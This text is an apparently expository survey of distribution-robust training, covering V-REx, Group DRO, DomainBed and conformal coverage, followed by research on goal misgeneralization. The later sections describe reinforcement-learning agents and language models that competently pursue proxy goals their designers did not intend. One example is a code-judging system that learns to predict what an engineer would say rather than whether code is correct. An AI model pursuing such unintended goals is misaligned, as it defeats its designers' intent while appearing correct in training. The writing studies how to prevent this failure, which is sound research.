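Setting λ<sub>min</sub> to zero gives the worst-group loss. Negative values extend the differences between the environments beyond what the data contain.

Colored MNIST, described earlier, shows why this can help. Color is wrong for 10 and 20 percent of the digits in its two training environments, and shape for 25 percent in both. For any mixture of the two environments, a classifier that uses only color has an error rate of at most 20 percent, so the worst-group objective prefers it to one that uses only shape. With weights of −7 and 8, however, color's error rate becomes

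$$-7(0.10)+8(0.20)=0.90,$$

which is exactly its error rate in the test environment. Shape's error rate stays at 25 percent for any weights that add up to 1. The extrapolated objective prefers shape as soon as λ<sub>min</sub> is below −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version, V-REx, more stable and effective. It penalizes the variance of the losses across environments:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}L_e(\theta)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\bigl(L_1(\theta),\dots,L_m(\theta)\bigr).$$

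A larger β gives more weight to equalizing the losses, even if some of them have to rise. The experiments also included invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

| Accuracy on Colored MNIST | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst-group objective | 88.9% | 22.3% |
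| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Best possible using shape | 75% | 75% |

Krueger and colleagues tuned some of the methods on the test set, so the results for those methods are optimistic. Still, the worst-group objective did little better than average-loss training, as expected when the test environment lies far outside the mixtures of training environments.

Extrapolation depends on the training environments differing in the same way as future ones will. If a cue fails for 1 percent of patients at every hospital, the loss from relying on it is the same everywhere, so V-REx has no difference to penalize.

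Unequal noise is an even bigger problem for V-REx than for Group DRO. In the example at the start of this section, dropping the cue lowers the sum of the losses from 1.0 to 0.7 but raises their variance from 0.01 to 0.0625, because the clean group improves and the noisy one can't. If β is above about 5.7, keeping the cue gives a lower V-REx objective than dropping it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can make predictions equally bad everywhere. It performed poorly on their simulated tasks with unequal noise, where IRM succeeded.

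### Tests on unseen environments

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. Group DRO treated each environment as a group. They gave every method the same search over settings and trained 45,900 networks.

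| Data for choosing settings | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Validation data from the test environment | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat the average accuracy of well-tuned average-loss training by more than one point, and Group DRO did slightly worse. Most of its deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, where it reached 33.7 percent and average-loss training reached 41.2 percent. On the other six datasets, it trailed by an average of 0.4 points. DomainNet's environments range from photographs to quick doodles, so Group DRO may have put much of its weight on images that are simply hard to recognize.

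These results don't contradict Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds, whose test set contains the same four groups as the training set. DomainBed tests models in new environments, and its groups don't separate the examples where a cue fails from those where it works.

The choice of validation data can also hide a method's benefit. On DomainBed's Colored MNIST, IRM's score rose from 51.8 to 70.2 percent when the validation data came from the test environment instead of the training environments. The score rose only from 52.0 to 58.5 percent for average-loss training and from 52.0 to 61.2 percent for Group DRO. When the test environment reverses the correlation between color and label, selecting models on data from the training environments favors those that use color. V-REx also scored only 52.1 percent on Colored MNIST when Krueger and colleagues chose its settings on the training environments.

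Later papers reuse DomainBed's figures. For instance, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) quotes 85.5 percent for average-loss training and 84.4 percent for Group DRO on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

New benchmarks from 2026 give similar results for specialized training methods in general. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They compared average-loss training with eight newer methods, though not Group DRO. None was consistently best, and they describe the overall gains as marginal. The gain was larger on faults in electric motors, where the best method reached 78.2 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for average-loss training.

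Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments with 13 training objectives. The alternatives to average-loss training rarely outperformed it consistently. Model selection was again a major obstacle. On new datasets, choosing checkpoints (saved versions of a network) using the training environments captured 53 percent of the gain that a perfect choice would have given. When the phone moved to a new position on the body, it captured 26 percent.

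### When accuracy is the only measure

Two equally accurate models can differ in how well their confidence matches their error rate. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 540 DomainBed runs, including some with Group DRO and V-REx. Among checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, the researchers chose the one with the most reliable probabilities. On the two datasets not used to develop the method, this choice improved the average quality of the probabilities in unseen environments, with no clear change in accuracy.

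Another 2026 paper measures reliability in the worst group directly. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) gave models the option of answering with a set of labels instead of one. Their method, conformal prediction, works in three steps:

1. Compute a score for each possible label of an image, with lower scores for labels that the model finds more plausible.
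2. On separate labeled images, find the threshold that 90 percent of the correct labels' scores don't exceed.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct label. The 90 percent guarantee applies to the average over all images, so coverage can be much lower in a small group. On Waterbirds, Octadion and colleagues used average loss to train a classifier on features from CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model. Its sets covered 89 percent of all test images but only 51 percent of the worst group. Waterbirds on land made up 2.5 percent of the images used to set the threshold, so even with coverage that low in this group, 91 percent coverage on the other images is enough to bring the average to about 90 percent.

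They then set a separate threshold for each group, without retraining the model. Worst-group coverage rose from 51 to 85 percent. The shortfall from 90 percent is about what they would expect from taking the lowest of four noisy estimates. This method requires the background of a new image but not its label, because it tests each candidate label against the threshold for that label and background. A background predicted from the image usually worked almost as well as the true one.

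Across four pretrained networks and two datasets, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Robust training helped with a shared threshold. In the CLIP example, retraining the last layer on balanced data gave 85 percent coverage, about the same as the ordinary model reached with separate thresholds.

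Accuracy and coverage can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same models. When Octadion and colleagues fine-tuned an entire 50-layer network on Waterbirds with three objectives, worst-group accuracy ranged from 47 to 74 percent, but worst-group coverage with separate thresholds differed by only 0.4 points. The least accurate model could therefore give sets about as reliable as the others, which accuracy alone would not show.

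High coverage alone is not enough either, because a set that contains every label always includes the right one but doesn't help identify it. In the CLIP example, separate thresholds raised the average size of the worst group's sets from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, out of two possible labels. Robust training may help keep these sets small. In five of the six settings where a comparison was possible, the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than average-loss training did, though the evidence was too weak to rank the methods.

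## How rare can corrective episodes be before an agent learns the wrong goal?

Spurious cues can mislead reinforcement-learning agents as well as classifiers. An agent may then pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even if every reward in training was correct. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

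This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. In CoinRun, the intended goal, or true goal, is to reach the coin, and the proxy goal is to reach the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent still has the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal. This excludes agents that get stuck or act at random, which often do less harm. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When a new partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept losing points, although it would have lost almost none by standing still.

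Behavior in training doesn't show which proxy an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies.

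An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59 percent of 50,000 levels where the coin was placed at random. When Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward with an invisible coin as with a visible one, which suggests that most of its successes were accidents. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as their baseline. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than the baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training.

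They then varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels greatly improved the result, and larger shares helped further. They tested no share between zero and 2 percent, so the experiment doesn't show how much rarer these corrective levels could be and still help.

A maze task gave a less encouraging result. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. The corner was now an imperfect guide to the cheese in much of the training, but the mice still relied on it unless the region was quite large.

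### What a proxy goal costs in training

The two results suggest that it matters both how often the proxy fails and how much reward the agent loses when it does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues include both in a formal account, which starts from the policy and the return. The policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and the return is the total reward in a level, with later rewards counting slightly less.

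A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the highest possible return under the true goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse could go to the corner and stay there, never reaching the cheese. The definition says "some policy" because another mouse with the same proxy goal might pass the cheese on its way.

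Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The main concern is the case where α is close to zero and β is close to one.

Theorem 1 concerns training that maximizes average return to within a tolerance ε of the best possible value, where returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than β*C* short of the best return there.

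The proof constructs such a policy π. In every level it does what is best for the proxy goal, and in each distinguishing level it does so in a way that loses more than *C*. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others. Writing *V*\* for the best possible average return,

$$V^{*}_{\text{train}}-V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

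In deployment the same policy loses more than *C* in a share β of levels:

$$V^{*}_{\text{deploy}}-V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\;>\;(1-\beta)\cdot 0+\beta\, C=\beta C.$$

Suppose that 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and the best possible average return is 0.80. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere then has an average return of at least 0.79. If a shortfall of 0.01 is acceptable in training, training may produce this policy. If every deployment level is distinguishing with *C* = 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.5 on average in deployment. The arithmetic is the same as in the hospital example.

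The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. Policies that pursue the true goal also meet the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't determine which kind training will find. That depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theory. A designer also can't look up ε like a training setting, because it measures how far training ended up from the best possible return, which is usually unknown.

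The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the largest possible loss in each distinguishing level. If the proxy policy loses only *d* on average in those levels, its shortfall in training is α*d*, and it meets the tolerance whenever

$$\alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon}{d}.$$

With ε = 0.01, a policy that loses 0.5 in each distinguishing level can persist through training if 2 percent of levels are distinguishing, and one that loses 0.1 can persist if 10 percent are. This may explain why the location proxy lasted so long in the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner first doesn't lose much if the cheese is a few steps from the corner.

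Shah and colleagues' game Monster Gridworld shows the same effect within single episodes. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Its training had included enough information to tell the goals apart, since it had received points for apples and never for shields. But overvaluing shields barely lowered its score while monsters were around. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, behaved as intended.

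### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how large α has to be in three tasks adapted from Langosco and colleagues. In each task, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid in which about a quarter of the cells are walls.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
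| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

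The experiments used domain randomization, the standard method of drawing new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. The researchers varied α from 0.001 percent to 10 percent and included 0 and 100 percent for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then measured the average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

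In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, the agents pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. To confirm that the agents had learned the wrong goal and didn't simply lack ability, the researchers also tested them on ordinary levels and scored them by the proxy goal. Agents that did badly on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones, and they competently reached the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, the agents carried more keys than they could use.

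These percentages correspond to large numbers of levels. Each round of training used 256 new mazes for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million mazes:

| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Average number per round | Total in 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,560 |
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 |

In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse did not learn to look for the cheese even after training on more than 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from its usual place. Slightly fewer were useful, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7 percent of such mazes.

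The average return in training would hardly reveal the problem. At α = 1 percent, a mouse that always ignores the cheese fails in only two or three additional mazes per round of 256. The cheese is out of reach in about 18 percent of the ordinary levels in this task, so the number of unsolvable mazes per round typically varies by about six in either direction by chance alone.

### Why the thresholds differ

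How rare corrective episodes can be depends partly on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids that mark the positions of the walls, the mouse and the objects. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the cheese one grid but repeated the dish's position on six, to make the dish easier to learn. When they used only one grid for the dish, the agents were fairly robust even at small values of α. Additional copies made domain randomization much more prone to goal misgeneralization. The mazes and rewards were the same throughout, so a threshold of 1 percent is not a property of the task alone.

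The amount of reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy also differs between the tasks. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets no reward. In Cheese in the Corner, the episode continues and the mouse can still find the cheese. In Keys and Chests, pursuing the proxy mainly delays opening chests. Rewards in these experiments lost 0.1 percent of their value per step, so opening a chest 50 steps later reduces its reward by only about 5 percent, unless time runs out first. These differences would make corrective levels more informative in Cheese on a Dish. This explanation is plausible but untested, since no experiment varied the lost reward while keeping everything else the same.

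In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the cheese in the distinguishing levels of Cheese in the Corner to a square around the corner, and varied the square's size up to the whole maze. Agents trained by domain randomization had low returns for every size. Larger regions did help in the earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, but there the cheese's position varied across all of the training levels, not just a small share of them. More variety within the distinguishing levels may help little if those levels are too rare.

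Even a modest change can be enough to teach the right goal if it affects every level. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each level, and these agents then found coins anywhere. Randomizing the cheese's position within a small region of the maze had helped much less. Perhaps this is because an agent heading for the end of a CoinRun level can easily miss a coin on the way, while a mouse in the corner of the maze is already close to the cheese.

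### More training

Longer training gives an agent more corrective levels without changing their share. It should also lower ε by bringing the agent's return closer to the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training on Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, further training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not prevent goal misgeneralization.

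The number of corrective levels could matter more than their share, at least in this task. At a share of 0.1 percent, 1.5 billion steps include about 11,700 corrective levels, not far below the 15,600 that were enough at a share of 1 percent in 200 million steps. At a share of 0.01 percent, 1.5 billion steps include only about 1,170. Testing this explanation would require training for roughly 15 billion steps at a share of 0.01 percent. Methods that find and repeat levels with high regret mostly did better within the original 200 million steps.

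A designer who can choose the training levels can raise the share of corrective ones instead of training longer. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 percent provides ten times as many in the same training time. This assumes the designer knows what the proxy is, or at least which levels would expose it.

### When no training level corrects the agent

If α is zero, training longer on the same levels can't help, because both goals earn the same reward. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training may produce one that pursues the other goal in new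 situations.

One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly. The system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when code contains a mistake too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data include no such code.

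Like Theorem 1, this result shows only what is possible. It assumes that the training method does not favor some agents over others when they do equally well in training, but real methods do. The result still rules out a guarantee based on training performance alone.

Experiments give some idea of those preferences. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found mostly the opposite in a much larger study. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular color and shape, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually had more influence than color, and a cross was the most influential shape. Neither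 feature appears to have a general advantage, and small differences in images or networks may determine which has more influence.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to every object for each agent. For 90 percent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not rewarded this consistency, since the agents had only seen one object at a time.

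Most of the agents went through two stages of training with different goals, and they continued to value features of the first goal after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that learns to seek red crosses and then red diamonds should care more about red, and less about diamonds, than one whose first goal was not red. When the goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could also change the final preferences significantly.

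Rare corrective episodes may therefore have less effect once an agent has a strong proxy goal that still earns most of the reward than they would have had at the start of training. Brown and Young did not test this directly, because they replaced the goal for a whole stage instead of mixing in rare exceptions.

### Language-model agents

Very few experiments have varied the share of corrective episodes for language-model agents. The closest test comes from Yang and colleagues, whose agents could use a search tool and learned to associate it with a piece of text in the prompt. The researchers varied what share of the training examples with this text called for a search. When that share was at least 80 percent, the agents clearly searched too often on mathematical questions with the same text. At 70 percent and below, the effect largely disappeared.

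A cue could fail in a fifth of its appearances and still mislead the agent, whereas in the maze tasks a failure rate of 10 percent was enough to correct the mouse. This is possibly because the agent could search unnecessarily and still answer correctly, so the reward may have done little to discourage needless searches. In support of this, adding a reward for searching only when necessary reduced the cue's influence to nearly zero without lowering accuracy. But the comparison with the mazes is loose, because Yang and colleagues measured which tool the agent chose, not which goal it pursued. They also leave open whether their threshold applies to other cues or to longer training.

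Reinforcement learning can reduce language models' reliance on spurious cues. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) followed models through training with rewards for answers that could be checked automatically. In models first fine-tuned on examples, a measure of reliance on spurious features fell from 39 to about 17 percent over 2,000 steps. This analysis compares successive stages of training, so it doesn't show how often a cue has to fail before a model abandons it.

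A language model can also pick up an unintended rule from a handful of examples, without reinforcement learning. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it often asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" All ten dialogues fit a rule of always asking at least one question. Shah and colleagues didn't test how many examples without unknowns would have corrected this. They also noted that they designed many of the examples in their paper to produce goal misgeneralization, so these are weak evidence of how common it is in practice.

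## Can a curriculum find the rare episodes and repeat them?

A curriculum is a rule that chooses what to train on next. When the designer doesn't know which levels expose a proxy goal, the curriculum has to find them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an objective for this called minimax expected regret, a game between the agent and a program called the adversary. The adversary chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets the best possible return when the cheese is there, so the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it.

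Let *V*(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ. The regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

If Λ is a distribution over levels and *G*(π; Λ) is the average regret under it, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Group DRO has the same form, with groups in place of levels and loss in place of regret. But it has a short list of groups and can estimate the loss of each one. A 13-by-13 grid allows about 10<sup>50</sup> arrangements of walls alone, so the adversary has to search for the levels where the agent does badly.

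### Why regret replaces low return

Regret matters in these mazes because some of them have no solution. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner and stays there, and that the cheese, where it is reachable, is 20 steps from the start:

| Maze | Mouse's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

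An adversary that minimized return would rate the second and third mazes equally. Once the mouse began to find the cheese in the second, the adversary would choose only the third, where there is nothing to learn.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced regret-based training to avoid this problem. They relate it and two other training methods to classical rules for decisions under ignorance. Training on uniformly random levels corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximizing the lowest return to Wald's maximin rule, and minimizing the highest regret to a rule of Savage's. They also prove that Savage's rule selects a policy that succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that successes and failures are clearly separated in reward.

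Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the return-minimizing version in Cheese in the Corner. About 80 percent of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable at most values of α (the share of distinguishing levels in training), compared with 18 percent of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents performed poorly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 shows that minimax expected regret rules out the kind of policy in Theorem 1, which pursues a proxy goal but comes within ε of the best average return. For every α, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment.

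The proof rests on the assumption that the policy observes the level, as a mouse does when it sees the whole maze. It can then act differently in each level, so a single policy can combine the best behavior for all of them. That policy has zero regret everywhere, which makes zero the lowest possible worst-case regret. It also means that the average regret under any distribution equals the shortfall from the best average return. For a policy π within ε of the minimum,

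$$V^{*}_{\text{deploy}}-V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)=G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;0+\varepsilon.$$

A policy that loses 0.5 in some distinguishing level has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5, however rarely that level appears in ordinary training. The policy therefore can't meet a tolerance of 0.01.

However, the same ε is much harder to achieve here than in Theorem 1. To have a worst-case regret of 0.01, a policy must be almost optimal in every maze, not just on average. This theorem removes the problem of rarity, but the optimization problem is harder, and the theorem doesn't show that any training method can solve it.

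The theorem also depends on several conditions:

- The adversary can choose any level that may occur in deployment, and the agent can train there.
- The reward is correct in the distinguishing levels.
- The adversary finds the worst distribution exactly. In a version where it may fall short by δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.
- The policy observes the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. Regret would then measure how far the agent falls short of the best possible return under the wrong reward, and the adversary could concentrate training on the levels where that reward is misleading.

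If the agent can't observe the level, it may be unable to reduce its worst-case regret to zero. Suppose cheese worth 1 point is behind one of two doors, and the mouse can open only one without knowing which is right. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5, and no policy has a lower worst case. Reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels then doesn't improve the minimax objective, even in levels where the cheese is in plain view. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) addresses this by optimizing in rounds. Each round lowers the bound on regret in levels that the adversary hasn't yet chosen, while preserving what earlier rounds achieved. In theory, each round has to reach an equilibrium before the next begins, which may never happen in practice.

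### Replaying and editing levels

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, which trains a network to build levels and a second agent to estimate the first agent's regret in them. The estimate is the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. The maze experiments use two later methods, which keep a buffer of levels with high estimated regret.

The simpler one is robust prioritized level replay, which comes from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. In the maze experiments, the buffer holds 4,096 levels, and each round of the algorithm takes one of two forms:

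1. **Search.** Generate 256 levels from the ordinary training distribution, run the agent in them and estimate its regret. Keep the levels with the highest estimates, but don't update the agent.
2. **Replay.** Draw levels from the buffer, favoring those with high regret. Train the agent on them and update their estimates.

Skipping the updates during search means training on less data, but it gives a stronger theoretical guarantee. Jiang and colleagues consider an equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share *s* of training comes from random levels, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium may exceed the lowest achievable value by up to 2*s*. This gap is at most 0.2 when *s* = 0.1, and it is zero when the agent skips updates on random levels.

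Replay helps because the agent can train on a rare level many times. With two search rounds for every replay round, the curriculum searches about 3.1 million mazes over 200 million training steps. If 0.1 percent of them are distinguishing, it finds about 3,100, enough to fill three quarters of the buffer, but if only 0.001 percent are, it finds about 31. The search also takes computing time. Each run in the two cheese tasks took about 80 minutes with regret-based methods, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

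ACCEL (2022) adds a third step. After each replay round, it randomly edits the replayed levels, making 12 edits per level in these experiments, and stores the results with high estimated regret. As *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains, the method assumes that small edits change regret only gradually. In the main maze experiments, edits could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore produce many similar levels from an existing distinguishing level, but could not create the first distinguishing level itself.

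### Estimating the best possible return

To compute regret, the adversary needs to know the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining it:

- The **max-latest** estimator uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in that level.
- The **oracle-latest** estimator uses the exact best return. In the cheese tasks, a program finds the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests.

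Both then subtract the current policy's average return. Few realistic tasks have an exact solution that a program can look up, so the oracle mainly shows what better estimates could achieve.

Max-latest can miss the regret caused by a proxy goal. If a mouse has gone to the corner every time it has visited a maze and never touched the cheese, its highest and current returns there are both zero. The estimated regret is therefore zero, although the true regret may be 0.98. The mouse has to reach the cheese by accident at least once before the estimator can detect the problem. PAIRED could fail in a similar way, because two agents that both ignore the cheese have equal returns.

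### Results in the mazes

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods were robust when 1 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent. At that share, its search would find only about 16 distinguishing levels in a cheese task, so its robustness must have come mostly from replay and editing.

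The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Replay without edits, using estimated regret, was the least robust overall, but in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Each level there has either three keys or three chests, so an agent can open at most three chests. But it is much less likely to find a chest by chance when there are only three. Its best past return therefore tends to underestimate the best possible return in the distinguishing levels, which makes its regret there look small. The adversary chose these levels no more often than they occurred in the training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because it let the adversary follow the biased estimates further.

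Regret-based training was also less sensitive than domain randomization to how prominent the proxy was. Repeating the dish's position in the agent's observations had little effect on regret-based training. The extra copies don't change how much reward the mouse loses by going to the dish, so the adversary can still detect that lost reward.

When the researchers placed the cheese at 122 positions in one maze, even some agents trained with the better, regret-based methods failed to collect it at some positions.

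When no training level was distinguishing, success depended on the edits:

| What ACCEL's edits could do | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Change the layout but not the type of level | Could not create a distinguishing level if training had none |
| Reset the type of level, making it distinguishing with probability α | Less robust than layout edits when α was positive |
| Place the cheese at random, or choose at random whether keys or chests were scarce | Filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0 |

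The last row does not show that a curriculum can discover rare levels without help. Moving the cheese to a random cell almost always creates a distinguishing level, so such levels were common among the edited mazes. The designer didn't have to know that the mouse was heading for the corner, but did have to let edits change the cheese's position.

### Alternatives to estimated regret

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of exact regret, because exact regret requires the optimal policy and is therefore intractable in complex environments. Learnability favors levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and is highest at *p* = 0.5. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives another reason to use learnability, citing earlier work in which regret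 estimates became noisy when rewards were sparse.

Learnability is well suited to teaching skills, but it could miss an established proxy goal. A mouse that finds the cheese in 2 percent of attempts at a distinguishing maze has a learnability score of 0.02 there, compared with 0.25 for a maze it solves half the time. Yet its true regret in the distinguishing maze is close to the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

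Better regret estimates are another option. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage, that identified challenging levels better than earlier estimators did. For proxy goals, the important test would be whether it can identify a level that looks easy because the agent has never seen the reward it is missing.

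### Prompt-GDRO for language models

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps the adversarial weights of Group DRO but groups prompts by the model's own success rate on each one. It builds on GRPO, a common training method that generates several answers to a prompt, here four, and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the mean of the four rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

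Prompt-GDRO adds four steps:

1. For each prompt, track pass@8, the rate at which at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, over recent attempts.
2. Sort the prompts into ten bins by this rate, from 0–10 percent up to 90–100 percent. A prompt changes bins only when its rate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so random fluctuations don't keep moving it back and forth.
3. For each bin *b*, keep a running average *S<sub>b</sub>* of the mean training loss. Using the mean keeps large bins from dominating merely because of their size.
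4. Multiply the advantages in each bin by exp(0.65 *S<sub>b</sub>*), up to a limit of 15.

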